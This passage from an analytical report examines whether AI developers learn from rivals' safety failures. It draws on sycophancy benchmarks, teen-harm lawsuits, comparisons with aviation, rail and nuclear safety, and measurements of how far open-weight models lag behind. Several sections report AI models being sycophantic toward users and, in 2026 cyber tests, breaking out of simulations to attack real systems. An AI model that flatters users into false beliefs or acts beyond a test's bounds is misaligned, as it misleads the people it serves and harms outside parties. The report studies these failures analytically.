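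The exercise seems to have improved the companies' tests more than their models. Anthropic said the exercise had helped it refine its tools. OpenAI said the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that GPT‑5, which it had released in the meantime, was already much less sycophantic. Anthropic later reported moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's tests probably didn't prompt this, since they didn't cover sycophancy.

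Newer measurements suggest that the problem is far from solved. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who argued for a false belief for up to 25 turns. They counted how often each tested model ended up asserting the false claim, including a few cases in which it had not known the right answer at the start.

| Model | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
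|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51% | 97% |

The models from OpenAI, which had the public failure, and Anthropic, which had studied the problem for years, did better than those from companies that had mostly watched. This fits the idea that developers learn more from their own experience than from a rival's, but four models are too few to show it. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its score.

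### Harm to teenage users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbot characters. More families sued in December. That month Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s, and in March 2025 it added activity reports for parents.

Other companies now had a clear warning, but OpenAI still had no parental controls in August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his suicide that April. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It launched parental controls at the end of September, five weeks after the Raines sued and about eleven months after the first lawsuit against Character.AI. In January 2026, it began using software to estimate which users were under 18.

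Meta also acted after a public failure of its own. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta changed the guidelines, announced parental controls in October and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

By then, regulators were involved. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about how their chatbots affected children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. When Character.AI announced late that month that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, it mentioned questions from regulators.

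Anthropic took a stricter approach by requiring everyone on Claude.ai to be at least 18. Users confirm their own age at sign-up, but Anthropic also looks for users who say they are younger and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It was also developing a way to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. Anthropic explains these rules by the general risk to young people and mentions no incident of its own. It may have learned from its rivals' failures, but an age limit also reduces a company's legal risk.

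### A weakness that Bing had already shown

Long conversations contributed to all three kinds of failure. Microsoft found in 2023 that they made Bing more likely to go wrong. Two years later, Anthropic's simulated users persisted until models that had at first given sensible answers gave worse ones, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards against self-harm could also become less reliable in long conversations.

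Single-message tests can miss this. In Anthropic's own tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 56% of longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations.

OpenAI had supplied the model behind Bing chat, so it was unusually well placed to understand the original failure. Microsoft's limit on exchanges was easy to copy, but it made the product less useful, and Microsoft soon began to relax it. The industry seems to have learned that long conversations were risky, but not to have found a remedy it was willing to keep.

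### Who prompted each change?

| Change | Date | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic begins testing for sycophancy | 2022 | Its own research |
| Google caps conversations in Bard | March 2023 | Bing's failure or its own tests |
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT‑4o update | April 2025 | Its own incident |
| xAI removes Grok's instruction | July 2025 | Its own incident |
| OpenAI launches parental controls | September 2025 | A lawsuit against it |
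| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | Lawsuits and regulators |
| Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters | January 2026 | Press reports and regulators |

Only one of these changes, the cap in Bard, plausibly had a rival's failure as its main cause. Rivals' failures could have contributed indirectly to others. The lawsuits against Character.AI drew attention to the whole industry, and a law that follows one company's failure also binds its competitors, who then have to change whether or not they have learned anything. This may not matter much to a teenager using the product, but a company that is only complying with a rule about parental controls has less reason to look for the next problem.

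### Failures that never happened

A list of repeated failures will make companies look worse at learning than they are. Suppose ten companies see a rival's chatbot fail, and six of them fix the same weakness in their own products. Two of the other four later fail in public. The list will include those two failures but not the six fixes. Companies rarely announce that they nearly released something harmful, and they may not know whether a fix prevented anything.

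A company that has had no similar public failure hasn't necessarily learned from another company's, either. Some never had the weakness, and some were lucky. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it withdrew the GPT‑4o update, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a similar fault in a much smaller product might never have made the news.

Running the same test on every company's models is a better way to look for hidden learning, since it includes companies that have never failed in public. To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments in favour. If many companies had quietly learned from GPT‑4o, later models should have been less sycophantic, but the trend from 2024 onwards was slightly upward and not statistically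 significant. They also rated how far each model flattered or criticised the user, and found no significant trend either. But they rated only first replies, so companies could have reduced flattery in long conversations without affecting the result.

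## Do firms in other hazardous industries learn from rivals' accidents?

Airlines, railroads and banks have decades of recorded failures, and studies of these records suggest that one firm's accident sometimes makes other firms safer. The clearest result comes from American freight railroads, which learned more from each other's accidents than from their own. This was largely because outside agencies worked out the causes and recommended or ordered changes, and frontier AI developers have little such help.

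### Freight railroads

Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, studied US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. They describe four ways for a railroad to learn from accidents:

- it analyses its own;
- it imitates what other railroads did after theirs;
- it adopts the recommendations of an outside agency that investigated a particular accident;
- it follows new regulations based on an agency's analysis of accidents across the industry.

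Other railroads' accidents taught a railroad more than its own did, and the benefit came by way of the recommendations and regulations.

The main American agency of this kind is the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It determines the probable causes of accidents, recommends changes and publishes its reports, but it can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. In testimony to Congress about freight rail accidents, the NTSB (2022) was still urging the industry, its unions and the government to heed the lessons of past investigations.

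Dahlin and Baum's result is encouraging about learning from rivals, but less so about doing it unaided. The railroads gained most when someone else had done the analysis, and sometimes when they had no choice. A developer that reads a competitor's account of an incident and changes its own tests is most like a railroad that imitates another railroad without that help.

In an earlier study, *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) examined when the largest freight railroads learned from each other, using accident costs over the same years as their outcome. Compared with railroads whose accident rates were near the level they aimed for, those whose rates were further away benefited less from their own experience and more from other railroads'. Baum and Dahlin favour the explanation that a firm performing about as expected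 makes small improvements to what it already does, while a firm with surprising results looks elsewhere for ideas.

If AI developers behave similarly, one that considers its safety record about normal will learn the least from a rival's incident. This would be unfortunate, because a developer that has missed break-ins to its own systems will think its record is normal. However, the two railroad studies have the same authors and cover the same industry and period, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

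### Airlines

In 1995 British Airways advised modifying Concorde's water deflector, but Air France had still not done so when one of its own Concordes crashed in 2000, according to the crash investigators. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, give this as an example of how unevenly airlines learn, even when they fly the same aircraft under strict regulation.

Their own study covers 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. The researchers tried to explain each airline's yearly number of these events per 100,000 departures, which averaged about four.

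They measured other airlines' experience by the total miles the industry had flown. This total had no statistically significant effect across all airlines. When they split the airlines into generalists, which fly many types of aircraft, and specialists, which fly one or a few, the total mattered only for the generalists. They estimated that a 10% increase in the industry's total miles was associated with about 0.27 fewer events per 100,000 departures at a generalist airline, where the average was 2.82. A stricter version of the model gave an effect more than twice as large.

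This is weak evidence of learning from rivals' accidents, because it is based on miles flown rather than accidents. Total miles also rise every year, along with the quality of aircraft and the number of safety rules, and Haunschild and Sullivan accept that the total probably reflects those changes too. They suggest that generalists may have better access to information about the industry and more staff to analyse it, and may face more pressure from regulators. Frontier developers can afford such staff, but regulators put much less pressure on them than on large airlines.

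### Varied causes and severe accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan's main finding is about an airline's own accidents. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and faulty maintenance, and calculated the variety of causes as −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An airline scores zero if all its accidents have the same cause, and about 1.39 (ln 4) if they have four equally common causes. They added up these scores over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight.

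Airlines whose earlier accidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes across accidents was associated with about 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or around 40% of the average. This effect was mostly limited to specialist airlines and did not appear at the largest airlines. Repeating a type of error did not make that error less common later, except in accidents with only one cause.

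An airline executive gave the researchers an example of why variety might help. The executive's airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot decided to take off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew repaired an engine problem but forgot to put some covers back, so both engines lost oil in flight. Because the accidents were so different, the airline looked harder instead of blaming the pilot and the crew separately, and found that both had been hurrying to meet its goal of on-time departures.

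The 2026 incidents in OpenAI's, Irregular's and AISI's tests also had different causes. A developer that knew only about Irregular's fault would probably check its own connections, while one that compared all three incidents would be more likely to ask why the models attacked real systems. Haunschild and Sullivan did not test whether variety in rivals' accidents helps, but rivals are an obvious place to look for failures that a developer has not had itself.

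Among the specialist airlines, those with more severe past accidents later had fewer events, but among the generalists they later had more. A severe accident may shock an airline into improving, or it may be a sign that the airline was already more dangerous. These results can't show which explanation is right.

### Banks and rockets

Similarity between firms seems to matter in banking. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that local failures and near-failures improved a US commercial bank's chances of survival more than non-local ones did. This held whether the troubled institution was another bank or a thrift, a savings institution in a neighbouring line of business.

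A bank can probably learn more easily from a nearby failure because both banks lend to similar people in the same local economy. For AI developers, the equivalent of being nearby would be using the same methods or suppliers. But survival is a tricky measure of learning, because a bank may survive longer simply by gaining a failed competitor's customers. It also measures what is good for the bank, and an AI developer could easily survive accidents that the public cares about.

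Failure is easier to measure in rocket launches. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. They also found that the size of a failure and an organisation's previous experience affected how well it learned. The study mainly compares failure with success, so it provides less evidence on whether a rival's failure is as useful as one's own.

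Launches are also an unusually favourable case for learning from rivals' accidents. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out that failures in this industry are high-profile and hard to conceal. Everyone in the business knows about a rocket explosion the same day, whereas Anthropic took months to find Claude's first known break-in.

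### Learning that may not be there

The statistical methods in several of these studies may exaggerate learning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* found apparent learning in random data, and it lists the airline study, the 2007 railroad study and the launch study among those that use models similar to the one it criticises.

The usual model predicts the next failure from two running totals, past successes and past failures. Between one failure and the next, only the total of successes grows, and the run always ends in a failure. In the fitted model, more past successes therefore raise the predicted risk of failure. Since the true failure rate is not rising, more past failures must lower the predicted risk to compensate, which looks like learning.

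The distortion can be large. When the researchers randomly assigned deaths to liver transplants and applied the usual model, past deaths appeared to make later ones much less likely. With the real deaths, the apparent learning was only about half as strong.

The critics do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, which differ from the basic model in ways that may reduce the problem. Haunschild and Sullivan, for example, count only the last three years of accidents, which is close to the remedy the critics recommend. Results about rivals should also suffer less from this distortion, because a rival's accident is not one of the outcomes the model predicts. But an industry's running total of accidents can only go up, and accident rates have fallen over the years for many reasons, so anyone who relates the two risks mistaking general progress for learning.

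### Failures that drop out of sight

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that firms can learn the wrong lessons from each other because they mostly see the survivors. Failed firms no longer exist, and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. As a result, a risky practice can look better than it is.

Suppose 100 firms take a gamble that will either double their profits or put them out of business, with equal odds, while 100 similar firms don't. On average, the gamble gains nothing. A few years later, about 50 of the gamblers are left, each earning twice as much as the cautious firms. Anyone who studies only the firms still in business will conclude that gambling raises profits on average.

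More information about the failed firms would help but might not be enough. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) quotes Denrell as saying that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same. An AI developer that releases a model after very little testing might similarly seem efficient until something goes wrong.

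Frontier developers have not gone out of business because of safety incidents, so Denrell's argument applies to them in a different form, in which competitors still see the companies but not their failures. In the spring of 2026, a follower could see that leading developers used Irregular's tests, apparently without trouble, and might reasonably have hired Irregular too, even though Claude had already attacked a real organisation in one of those tests.

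Studying only failures causes the opposite problem. Haunschild and Sullivan note that it is hard to tell whether the causes found after an accident were also present on flights that landed safely. If they usually were, removing them may achieve little. Similarly, most runs of Irregular's faulty test stayed inside the simulation, and a rival would need records of those runs to tell what was different about the ones that led to break-ins.

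### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no serious damage. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

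John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had called for clearer instructions to operators 13 months earlier, but the company had not passed these on to its customers. Davis-Besse was about as good a warning as an industry can hope for, since it involved similar equipment and a similar error, and nobody was hurt. It did not help the operators at Three Mile Island because it never reached them in a form they could use.

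In December 1979 the utilities that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to prevent this from happening again. The institute collects reports of unusual events from all the plants, picks out the important ones and sends every operator its recommendations. It also regularly inspects and grades each plant, using a team that includes staff from other utilities. The inspectors check, among other things, whether the plant has acted on the recommendations.

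*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why nuclear utilities took part in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After Three Mile Island, their executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each utility had a stake in the performance of the worst operator. The institute used this shared interest by showing chief executives, in front of their peers, how their plants compared. It kept its inspection reports confidential, which made it easier for utilities to be open about problems at their plants but harder for the public to judge those plants.

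Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania but did not get the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Rees, the institute's influence depended partly on there being a regulator that could close a plant.

American nuclear plants ran more reliably after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably deserves some of the credit. Its effect is hard to measure because the regulator tightened its rules and operators gained experience during the same years. Every nuclear utility also joined the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

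### How much of this applies to AI?

| | US airlines, 1983–97 | US nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 310 | Dozens | A handful |
| Failures to learn from | About 90 recorded a year | Few serious accidents, many minor events | Few confirmed incidents, an unknown number missed |
| Pace of technical change | Years | Decades | Months |
| Main investigators | NTSB | The regulator and the institute | Mostly the developers themselves |
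| Competition for customers | Often strong | Usually weak | Strong |

Because there are so few frontier developers, their chief executives could all meet, as the larger group of nuclear executives did, and any company that stayed away would be conspicuous. But each developer also has few others to learn from, and researchers will never have 310 developers to compare.

Even with few accidents, AI developers could have plenty to study if they recorded and examined minor failures, as nuclear plants do. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, as Anthropic's search of its records showed.

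The speed of technical change is a more serious difficulty. Haunschild and Sullivan's model worked best when an accident from the previous year counted three times as much as one from three years earlier, even though airlines often fly the same aircraft for decades. In AI, three years covers several generations of models, and AISI went wrong by relying on its judgment of earlier ones. Lessons about keeping records, checking contractors' work and stopping a test when something looks odd should last much longer than lessons about how a particular model behaves, which will probably go out of date quickly.

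AI falls furthest short on independent investigation, which the railroad results suggest matters most. METR's review of Anthropic's incidents is a step toward it, but the review was voluntary and temporary. The NTSB is legally required to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, whether or not the airline wants it to. It also has no product to sell, so airlines have less reason to suspect that its explanations are self-serving.

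Firms can learn from their rivals' accidents while competing with them. Airlines compete for passengers and have still become much safer, with an agency that publishes the causes of their accidents. Nuclear utilities could learn from each other more easily, because most had a local monopoly and lost no customers by helping another utility. AI developers compete at least as hard as airlines but have no agency that publishes the causes of their safety failures.

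AI developers also lack some of the fear that led nuclear utilities to cooperate. A major AI disaster could lead to restrictions on every developer, which would give them all a reason to help the weakest. After a smaller incident, though, customers can switch to a competitor within days. A developer that expects to gain those customers has much less reason to help its rival than a utility that expects to lose its own plant if another utility has an accident.

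## How far behind are followers, and what does catching up cost?

Catch-up lag is the time between when a leader first has a capability and when a follower does. A developer's catch-up lag largely determines how long it has to act on a rival's failure.

The best measurements of the gap are for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 2026 the strongest of these were two to eight months behind the best closed models, depending on the model and the test. The leading companies are closer together and overtake one another every few weeks. Catching up takes less computing power than leading, but a developer with a tenth of a leader's computing power will probably remain a follower.

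### Measuring a lag

To measure how far a new open-weight model lags behind closed models, a researcher picks a test and plots the best score any closed model had reached by each date. The researcher then finds the date when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. The lag is the time between that date and the open-weight model's release.

Raschka (2026) used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. A follower that releases a model every four months, each two months behind on release day, is therefore four months behind on average.

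Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the lag for each day of a period and averages the results. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. The index uses all the results together to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so a plain average would favour those tested on easier ones.

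The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method, borrowed from the study of school exams. In CAISI's version, the chance *p* that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then converts θ to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. In its tests OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, scored 800. The difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT‑5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

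Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier between January 2023 and October 2025, or about 7 points on Epoch's scale. From January to May 2026, the average gap was four months, or 8 points. For comparison, GPT‑4 has about 126 points on this scale and GPT‑5 has 150.

This is not strong evidence that the gap grew. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch counted a follower as caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the follower had to score higher, the lag would be six months instead of four, and that difference is larger than the change between the two periods.

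### The answer depends on the test

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only about two months behind. It scored 97% to GPT‑5.5's 100% on one set of competition maths problems, which leaves little room to tell them apart, but 44% to 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages.

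CAISI's longer estimate of the lag is more believable, because DeepSeek picked its own benchmarks, while CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own set-up. But CAISI isn't disinterested either, since its duties include advancing American leadership in AI.

Estimates of the lag also differ for older models. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT‑4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and that Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so.

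A trend on one index can also mislead. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on a popular index and projected that the lag of open-weight models would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on a related index from the same company.

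Most known biases make followers look closer than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Leading companies also don't release some of their best models, so the best public models may be well behind the best that exist.

### Lags in cybersecurity

The lag in cybersecurity is the most relevant one for the break-ins of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. On these, the Chinese open-weight model GLM‑5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a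 company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM‑5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has fewer tests of this kind. The result also does not show whether a model stalls in a long attack because it lacks the skill or because it loses track of its plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

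Later results don't suggest that the gap has closed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM‑5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM‑5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models to estimate that lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research estimate that open models are about 5.7 months behind, based on how long the tasks they can complete would take a human.

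| Test | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 months |
| US government tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM‑5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
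| Simulated network attack | GLM‑5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | GLM‑5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release |

Even a seven-month lag may be too short for a follower to learn from a leader's failure. GLM‑5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June, after a lag of several months. But Anthropic did not disclose Opus 4.6's January break-in until September, too late for the makers of GLM‑5.2 to have learned from it.

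### A lead that lasts seven weeks

Open-weight developers have been followers for years, but the leading company changes often. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT‑4, released in March 2023, had the longest run at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

Some of these changes may not mean much. In Epoch's data from May 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT‑5.2, released 23 days later, scored 153.7. Each score has an uncertainty range about 10 points wide, so the scores don't reliably show which model was better.

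Developers that fall behind don't stay behind, either. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, and that Google was closer to the top than it had been since February.

The leading companies are therefore mostly developing models at the same time, rather than one leading while the others watch and wait. A final training run might take three months, which is longer than the typical lead lasts. A developer that regains first place seven weeks after losing it must usually have begun its new model before it was overtaken. A warning from one company may therefore come too late for the others.

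A company can still be far ahead in one field. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If a leader has a dangerous capability months before anyone else, its failures are more useful as warnings to other developers, provided it reports them promptly.

### How fast does the cost of catching up fall?

A follower usually needs less computing than the leader did to reach the same capability, because methods and data improve in the meantime. Suppose the computing needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. Estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60, mainly because they measure different things.

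The estimate of about 3 is based on how accurately models predict ordinary text. It captures improvements in model design and in the first stage of training, but it misses much of the later training that makes a model good at reasoning or using tools. An estimate of about 6 uses benchmark scores, which reflect more of that later training.

The estimates of 16 to 60 measure only catch-up progress, comparing the first model to reach a given score with the most efficient later models that match it. The first model is often inefficient because its developer was focused on reaching a new level rather than on efficiency. Later developers know that the level is reachable, and they can train on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. They can also concentrate on the benchmarks that people watch, so some of the apparent efficiency gain may disappear in ordinary use.

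In Epoch's data, the estimate depends heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek‑V3, from December 2024, used about a sixth as much training computing as GPT‑4 had 21 months earlier. That means the computing needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the true figure should be higher because V3 also scored 7 points more. In May 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then three months old, with roughly an eighth of the computing. At that rate, *g* would be nearly 4,000.

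The second figure is not credible. Companies differ in efficiency at any given moment, and a calculation based on two models only three months apart counts that difference as progress over time. Estimates from many models over several years are more reliable, though they still depend on guesses about how much computing power secretive companies used.

### The bill for a 100-million-dollar run

If a leader spends *C* on computing for a training run, a follower *t* years behind pays *C* × *g*^−*t* for the same capability. With *g* at 6, a follower four months (a third of a year) behind pays 6^(−1/3), or about 55%, of what the leader paid. The table gives the follower's cost in millions of dollars when the leader's run cost 100 million.

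| *g* | One month behind | Four months behind | Eight months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 69 | 48 |
| 6 | 86 | 55 | 30 |
| 16 | 79 | 40 | 16 |
| 60 | 71 | 26 | 7 |

A one-month lag saves the follower fairly little on any of these estimates. At four months the follower saves between $31 million and $74 million, and the uncertainty about *g* affects the saving more than whether the lag is three months or four.

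The sum assumes that the follower has access to the improvements behind the falling cost, and it covers only the final run, leaving out staff, data, failed runs and experiments. Most of AI companies' spending on computing goes to experiments. If the leader in this example also spent 400 million dollars on experiments, and the follower could skip half of them because the leader's product showed which approach worked, the follower would save 200 million dollars, far more than it could save on the final run. If it had to repeat them all, its total saving would be modest.

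Safety testing is also missing, and its cost may not fall along with the cost of training. Suppose proper testing costs each company $10 million. That adds 10% to the leader's $100 million bill, but 38% to a follower's $26 million bill. As a capability becomes cheaper to reach, testing takes up a larger share of the budget, and companies may be more tempted to cut it.

### Can spillover make up for a tenfold shortage?

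The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on computing in 2025 as Anthropic did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies in this position probably can't compete at the frontier by using their computing better, though it describes the evidence as limited.

A clever method doesn't help a follower catch up if the leaders benefit from it equally. If it halves everyone's costs, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. A company short of computing power has a reason to be inventive, but a rich one can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. Junior researchers earn around 350,000 dollars a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with 100,000 to 200,000 at DeepSeek.

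Copying can be fast. A small academic team came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information and perhaps half the computing. The team's program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months. Epoch reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

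Epoch gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need to train a model, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn everything they need from their rivals' products. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch thinks distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold but does not close a tenfold one.

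The cost formula supports the same conclusion. For time alone to cut its bill to a tenth, a follower would have to be about 25 months behind if *g* is 3, 15 months if it is 6, 10 months if it is 16 and 7 months if it is 60. A four-month lag would give the same saving only if *g* were 1,000.

But Epoch is asking whether a poorer company can compete at the frontier, and a company that never does can still follow closely behind. A developer six months behind may still have a model that can break into a corporate network. For safety, how long only a few developers have a capability may matter more than which of them ranks first.

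### DeepSeek since R1

DeepSeek is the best-known test of this argument. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. If that is right, DeepSeek nearly matched o1 on those benchmarks with a tenth of the computing.

R1 still arrived 130 days after o1's first public version, by Raschka's count. The figure for o1 is also speculative, since it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT‑4o and spent relatively little on the extra training. The comparison covers only final training, not the rest of what DeepSeek spent to develop R1. Epoch thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

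The method behind reasoning models was also an unusually large improvement, and companies could copy it before anyone had scaled it up very far. Epoch allows for this kind of exception. A follower may do best just after such a breakthrough, when knowing the idea matters more than having the most chips.

DeepSeek has not repeated the feat so clearly. The updated R1 of May 2025 was about 5 points behind OpenAI's o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and DeepSeek‑V3.2, released that December, was about 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The uncertainty ranges are so wide that the difference between the two gaps may be noise, but DeepSeek was not closing in. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was eight months behind on CAISI's tests and about five months behind on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks.

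This record supports Epoch's conclusion, since DeepSeek has followed the leaders without overtaking them. Epoch's figures also imply that DeepSeek trained V3.2 with about a sixteenth of the computing OpenAI had used for GPT‑5 four months earlier, although the GPT‑5 figure is speculative. V3.2 scored only 3.5 points less than GPT‑5. This kind of result fits the higher estimates of *g* better than it fits 3, but DeepSeek is known for its efficiency, and a typical follower would probably do worse.

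R1's benchmark scores may also have overstated its abilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM‑5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model can match a leader's test scores well before it can do the same work.

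DeepSeek's clearest advantage is now price. AISI calculated that a long attempt at the simulated network attack would cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. Someone could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although V4 Pro didn't get as far, and a list price may not cover a company's costs.

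## How does technical knowledge reach followers, and do safeguards come with it?

A follower can catch up cheaply only if the leader's knowledge reaches it. Much of that knowledge does, through products, published papers, downloadable models, new employees, shared suppliers and occasional leaks. Developers can also train their models on the outputs of a rival's models, with or without the rival's permission.

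Safeguards spread less reliably than abilities. Most of these routes carry a model's abilities, but many protections are filters, monitoring and staff procedures that stay inside the leader's company. US government tests found very weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models in 2025 and safeguards of mixed quality in a newer Chinese model in 2026. But the agency that ran the tests has an interest in the result, and the tests can't show whether copying caused the weaknesses.

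### Products, papers and downloads

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it did not publish its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek still had a comparable model about four months later. Knowing that it was worth training a model to reason at length may have been much of what DeepSeek needed, though it may already have been doing similar work.

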